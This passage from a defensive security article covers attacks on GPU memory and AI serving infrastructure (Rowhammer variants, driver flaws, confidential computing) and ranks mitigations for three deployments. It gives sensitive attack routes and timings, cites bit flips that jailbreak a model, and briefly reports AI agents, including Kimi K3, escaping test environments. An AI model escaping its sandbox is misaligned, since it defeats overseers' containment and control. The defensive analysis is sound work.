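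NVIDIA's stated aims are broader. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among the goals, including devices that intercept traffic on the PCIe bus or to DDR memory. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Using a $1,000 device on a DDR5 memory connection seems to count as a basic attack. But NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD to protect the server's memory, and neither company promises to stop such a device, so a customer should rely only on their narrower promise.

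#### Attacks without a soldering iron

Software attacks on the CPU side can have similar consequences, since a confidential VM holds the data before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite several against Intel and AMD. The newest, TELESCOPE (2026), leaks encrypted data from Intel TDX through the performance counters of a sibling processor core. New firmware or microcode can often fix these flaws, unlike the weakness behind TEE.fail, so it matters whether the customer's attestation check rejects machines that haven't been updated.

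### Protection against the four attackers

Confidential computing on GPUs is meant to protect AI workloads from the machine's operator. An operator who fully controls the host's software should not be able to read the weights or prompts, but can still observe some activity and can always shut the service down. An operator with physical access, or with an attestation key stolen from another machine, may be able to defeat the protection.

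Whether confidential computing protects against a user who can run code on the machine depends on where their account is. If it is on the host, even gaining root should not let them read the VM's data. If it is inside the VM, confidential computing doesn't separate them from the model server. The GPU driver also runs inside the VM, so a driver bug could give them control of the whole VM.

Confidential computing removes most of a co-tenant's opportunities to attack, mainly because customers share less hardware. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU belongs to a single VM, which rules out attacks by another customer on the same card. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, one of the tools MoEcho used to recover text. Customers with separate GPUs can still cause each other delays in the host's memory, and encryption does not hide those delays.

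Confidential computing does not stop a remote user who exploits a bug in the customer's own program, because the attack does not need to break any of the protective layers. Suppose a GPU kernel in the model server has a buffer overflow. The attacker's prompt enters the VM as an ordinary request, and the VM encrypts it and sends it to the GPU. The GPU verifies that the prompt was not altered in transit, decrypts it and passes it to the faulty kernel. When the kernel writes past the end of its buffer and into the weights, the firewall does not block the write, because the customer's program is writing to the customer's own memory.

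Attestation doesn't help either. It can confirm that the machine is running the software the customer approved, but the bug is part of that software. If the attacker then takes control of the VM, they can read the decrypted weights and other users' prompts, just as the model server can.

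## Which protections should an AI operator use now?

A company that runs AI models should first keep its serving software, GPU drivers and container tools up to date, and avoid running different customers' code on the same GPU. These steps deal with flaws that are easier to exploit than weak memory cells. It should then turn on ECC and the IOMMU, which matter most on GDDR6 cards, where researchers have flipped bits and taken over the host.

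The best order depends on who can reach the GPU. The table applies the four kinds of attacker to three common deployments.

| Deployment | Remote user | Co-tenant | User who can run code on the machine | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat service on dedicated HBM accelerators | Main danger | None on the card | An intruder with a staff login | Only if the machines are rented |
| Several customers' containers on one GDDR6 card | Through any customer's public service | Main danger | Every customer | Customers have to trust it |
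| Training run on rented machines | None, since outsiders send no requests | Only if others share the server | A malicious software package, or an intruder | Main concern |

### What the measures cost

| Measure | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | About 6% of memory and up to 10% of speed on GDDR6 cards | GPUThor defeated it on an A6000 |
| IOMMU | Slows programs that move a lot of data | Does not protect GPU memory, or a driver that trusts the GPU's messages |
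| One customer per GPU | Idle capacity | The customer can still attack the host |
| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Only some data-centre cards have them | Timing leaks remain, and their effect on page-table attacks is unknown |
| Driver and container updates | Testing and a restart | Fix only known flaws |
| Clearing memory | A short delay between jobs | Does not protect data in use |
| Checking weights against hashes | A small share of memory bandwidth | Misses altered code and stolen weights |
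| Watching ECC reports | Staff time | Misses silent errors |

ECC takes up 3 gigabytes of the memory on a 48-gigabyte RTX A6000, so a model that only just fits without ECC would no longer fit. If ECC also slows a service by the full 10%, the service needs about 11 cards to do the work of 10.

#### Checking weights

Changing even one bit of a model's weights changes their hash, or digital fingerprint. A company can store the hash of each layer's weights when it releases a model, then recalculate the hashes on the GPU while the model runs. An RTX A6000 can read up to 768 gigabytes per second, so reading 16 gigabytes of weights takes at least 0.02 seconds. Computing the hashes takes more time, but the server can check one layer at a time between requests.

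Checking a model's hashes can reveal tampering that monitoring the quality of its answers might miss. Lin and colleagues cite research in which at most 25 chosen bit flips "jailbroke" a language model, meaning that it answered requests it should have refused. Such a model may otherwise behave normally, but its hashes would no longer match.

Hashes of the weights would not detect altered code, such as the cuBLAS instruction changed in GPUBreach. To catch such changes, the server can regularly run a fixed input and compare the output with a stored answer. Even a few test images would have exposed the classifiers that GPUBreach sabotaged. Neither check is reliable against an attacker who already controls the GPU's memory, since they could also alter the checking code.

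#### Watching for memory errors

NVIDIA's driver writes numbered error reports, called Xid messages, to the operating system's log. *User Visible Statistics*, part of NVIDIA's guide to GPU memory errors, lists the ones that concern ECC.

| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xid 94 | An ECC error that the GPU contained |
| Xid 95 | An ECC error that the GPU could not contain |
| Xid 63 | The GPU has recorded a row for replacement |
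| Xid 64 | The GPU failed to record a row for replacement |
| Row-remapping failure flag | A replacement has failed, for example because the bank has no spare rows left |

These reports would expose a careless attacker, because ECC detected nearly all the multi-bit errors that GPUThor caused on the A6000. An attacker can avoid those errors by searching for the right cells one at a time, which takes about four days, but the search still causes single-bit flips that ECC corrects and counts.

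Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. At the rate GPUThor flips bits on an A6000, an attack could reach that point within hours. An operator should record the counter every few minutes and set an alarm for a sudden rise, because a total checked once a week could look stable.

Faulty memory produces the same signals as hammering. If the errors move with one customer from card to card, hammering is the more likely cause. If they continue on the same card after the customer leaves, the memory is probably failing.

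Monitoring tools need updates too. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists July patches for DCGM Exporter, which passes GPU measurements to monitoring systems.

### A public chat service on dedicated HBM accelerators

Suppose a company serves a chat model on accelerators that it shares with nobody. The public can send prompts but can't run GPU code, so they can't hammer memory or time another program's work. To attack the system, a remote user needs a bug in the serving software. Such a bug, like those found in vLLM, could crash the service, leak other users' data or possibly give the attacker control of the serving program, and with it the weights.

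The most valuable measure is to install updates to the serving software promptly. The company should also turn off any input types it doesn't need. For example, a text-only service doesn't need to accept embeddings, and one of the vLLM flaws could be exploited through them. Having the host limit the size of each request would also block attacks on some bugs that nobody has found yet.

The next priority is to limit what an attacker can do after taking over the serving program. The program should run without root privileges, and HMM should be turned off so that a bug in a GPU kernel can't spread to host memory. A cap on outgoing traffic also makes weights hard to steal. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A 500-word answer takes about 3 kilobytes, so a service that sends a million of them a day sends only 3 gigabytes. With a cap of 6 gigabytes a day, a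 thief using all the spare capacity would need about 47 days to copy the model.

Staff accounts need equal care, since an intruder with the right login can copy the weights from storage without touching a GPU.

If the company writes its own GPU kernels, it should test them with CUDA 13.1's checking option. Running CuSafe in the live service would catch more errors, but a 13% slowdown is hard to justify for a service that mostly uses well-tested libraries. Weight hashes and fixed test inputs add much less overhead.

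Rowhammer is a low priority here because known attacks have failed on GPUs with HBM, including an A30 that Lin and colleagues tested, and a remote user could not run one. ECC should still stay on because it also corrects ordinary memory faults. Google Cloud tells customers that ECC protects its GPU memory.

A company that rents its machines and doesn't trust the cloud operator can use confidential computing, which slows a well-tuned server by a few per cent. It doesn't protect against attacks by remote users.

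### Several customers' containers on a shared GDDR6 card

Suppose a small cloud company runs containers from four customers on one RTX A6000. Every customer can run CUDA code, so any of them could be the attacker. With ECC off, one customer could read or change the others' models and take over the host.

Even with ECC on, a customer can disrupt the service by forcing resets. Lin and colleagues estimate that GPUThor could make the machine unavailable 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day.

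In order of value, the company should:

1. **Give each customer their own GPU and virtual machine.** A separate GPU protects customers from each other but not the host, and Lin and colleagues assumed a single user when they took over a host with ECC on. If the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, an attack on the driver gives them root only there, where they may have it already. The IOMMU must confine the card to that machine's memory.
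2. **Update the container toolkit and the driver.** The toolkit should be version 1.17.8 or later, because the flaw in earlier versions is far easier to exploit than Rowhammer.
3. **Turn on the IOMMU and check that it works.** It is often off by default.
4. **Turn on ECC.** This stops the older Rowhammer attacks and makes GPUThor much slower.
5. **Watch the error reports.** With ECC off, there are no corrected errors to count.

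The first measure, giving each customer a separate card, is the most expensive. If four customers each need a card a fifth of the time, the company must have four cards instead of one, and each is idle 80% of the time. The Next Web points out that this conflicts with the business of smaller AI clouds, which sell shared GPU time by the hour. A company that can't afford separate cards should at least share them only among customers it has reason to trust.

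Driver updates are urgent because new flaws appear regularly. NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. MITRE's official record of the most severe one, *CVE-2026-24187*, rates it as easy to exploit for anyone with an ordinary account on the machine. A May notice from OSG (2026) lists the affected Linux driver branches as R535, R580 and R595.

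Clearing memory matters when a card passes from one customer to another. NVIDIA's software already cleared freed memory in the GPUBreach tests. If the company uses AMD cards, it should check that they have the fix for LeftoverLocals. Clearing doesn't help when customers share a card at the same time, because an attacker who controls the page tables can read data still in use.

#### Changing the card

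An operator could also use a card on which GPUThor failed. Lin and colleagues tried their patterns on 1 gigabyte of memory in each of several other cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, which also use GDDR6, and found no bit flips. These cards are a better choice than an A6000, but a new pattern might work on them, and the driver flaw behind GPUBreach also affects the L4.

A data-centre card with MIG would let the company keep several customers on one GPU, but MIG relies on the driver to set up the partitions correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026) describes a flaw in that step that could corrupt data or freeze the card when someone changes the partitions. The company should install the fix and avoid changing partitions while customers' programs are running.

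### A training run on rented machines

If a company rents several servers for a month to train a model, the cloud operator could copy the training data or the unfinished weights. Someone who can run code on the servers could do the same, or alter the weights so that the company trains a faulty model without noticing. That person doesn't need a login, because a software package that a training script downloads also runs on the GPU, according to The Next Web.

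The company should start by using a separate account for the run, with access only to the data the run needs, and by installing only fixed, checked versions of each package. It may also be responsible for the driver. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* tells customers to install NVIDIA's drivers themselves after they create a virtual machine, so a customer who never updates them is left with flaws that later versions fix.

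Next, the company should rent whole servers with HBM accelerators, so that no other customer shares the machine. Before the run starts, it should check that ECC is on with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool. This check matters for workstation cards, because GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default. If a provider doesn't let customers turn it on, the company should choose another.

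Weights change at every training step, so a company can't check them against a stored hash during the run. But training programs save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. The company can hash each checkpoint as it is saved, store the hashes separately, and check a checkpoint against its hash before restarting from it or releasing the model. To detect changes during the run, it can compare the hashes of weights on different GPUs. In many training set-ups, several GPUs hold the same weights after each step, so a GPU whose hash differs from the others has an error. This doesn't work if each GPU holds a different part of the model with no second copy.

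Confidential computing is the main technical protection against the cloud operator, but it slows training. The slowdown of 11 to 24% on eight B200 GPUs would extend a 30-day run to between 33 and 37 days, and the slowdown across several servers could be larger. Confidential computing is easiest to justify for small runs on very sensitive data, such as medical records. For other runs, a contract with a reputable provider may be enough, though it wouldn't stop a dishonest employee.

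### How serious is the risk today?

Attacks on GPU memory have worked in the laboratory, but published accounts don't report any use against a real AI service. When GPUHammer appeared in July 2025, TechSpot reported that nobody was actively exploiting it. Root, writing about GPUThor in September 2026, still called such attacks complex and largely theoretical. The confirmed real-world attacks on GPU software targeted phone drivers.

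This lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A silent error leaves no warning in the log, and an operator could easily blame a faulty card for a crash caused by hammering. The risk has also probably risen, because the researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November.

For now, an attacker usually has easier options.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Time or effort |
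|---|---|---|
| Stolen password or access key | A login that can read the stored weights | As long as the download takes |
| Unpatched container toolkit | Permission to start a container | A three-line file |
| Unpatched driver | An ordinary account and a working exploit | Not published |
| GPUThor with ECC off | CUDA access to an RTX A6000 | About 1 minute to control the page tables |
| GPUThor with ECC on | The same, with no other users on the card | About 4 days of searching, then under 2 minutes |

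The most direct way to take a model's weights is to download them with stolen credentials. This works whichever accelerator the operator uses, and the download may look like ordinary staff activity. ECC, the IOMMU and memory-safe GPU code would not prevent it.

The last two rows show why ECC is still useful even though GPUThor can defeat it. ECC increases the time an attacker needs on an A6000 from about a minute to four days, which gives the operator a chance to notice the corrected errors.

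AI agents that write and run their own code need the same restrictions as an untrusted customer. The Next Web reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, and that OpenAI's agents escaped from another in July. Neither escape used a hardware flaw.

Rowhammer alone therefore justifies changes now in only one of the three deployments, the shared GDDR6 card, because a customer who rents time on it already has the access the attack needs. For the chat service and the training run, software flaws and stolen logins are more pressing than Rowhammer.

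### AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators

AMD has published advice for its GDDR6 graphics cards but not for Instinct, its line of data-centre accelerators. In a December 2025 notice on GPUHammer, AMD lists Radeon products from the RX 5000 to the RX 9000 series and says that ECC will help protect against bit flips. AMD doesn't report any flips on its own cards in the notice. The notice predates GPUThor, so its advice may be too optimistic if a similar attack works on Radeon memory.

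There is too little evidence to judge Instinct. The LeftoverLocals researchers didn't test an Instinct GPU, and the Toronto team tried its Rowhammer attacks only on NVIDIA GPUs.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are AI accelerators that the companies designed themselves. Their hardware and software differ from NVIDIA's, so the experiments on NVIDIA's page tables, return addresses and MIG partitions provide little evidence about them. Both kinds of chip do use HBM, and researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU. The NVIDIA results don't show whether a customer's program could activate rows fast enough to do this on a TPU or a Trainium chip.

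A company that rents any of these accelerators can ask the provider whether two customers ever share a chip, what clears the chip's memory between customers, how much host memory the chip can reach, and what happens after an uncorrectable memory error. The advice about updates, logins, outgoing traffic and checkpoint hashes applies whichever chip the company uses.
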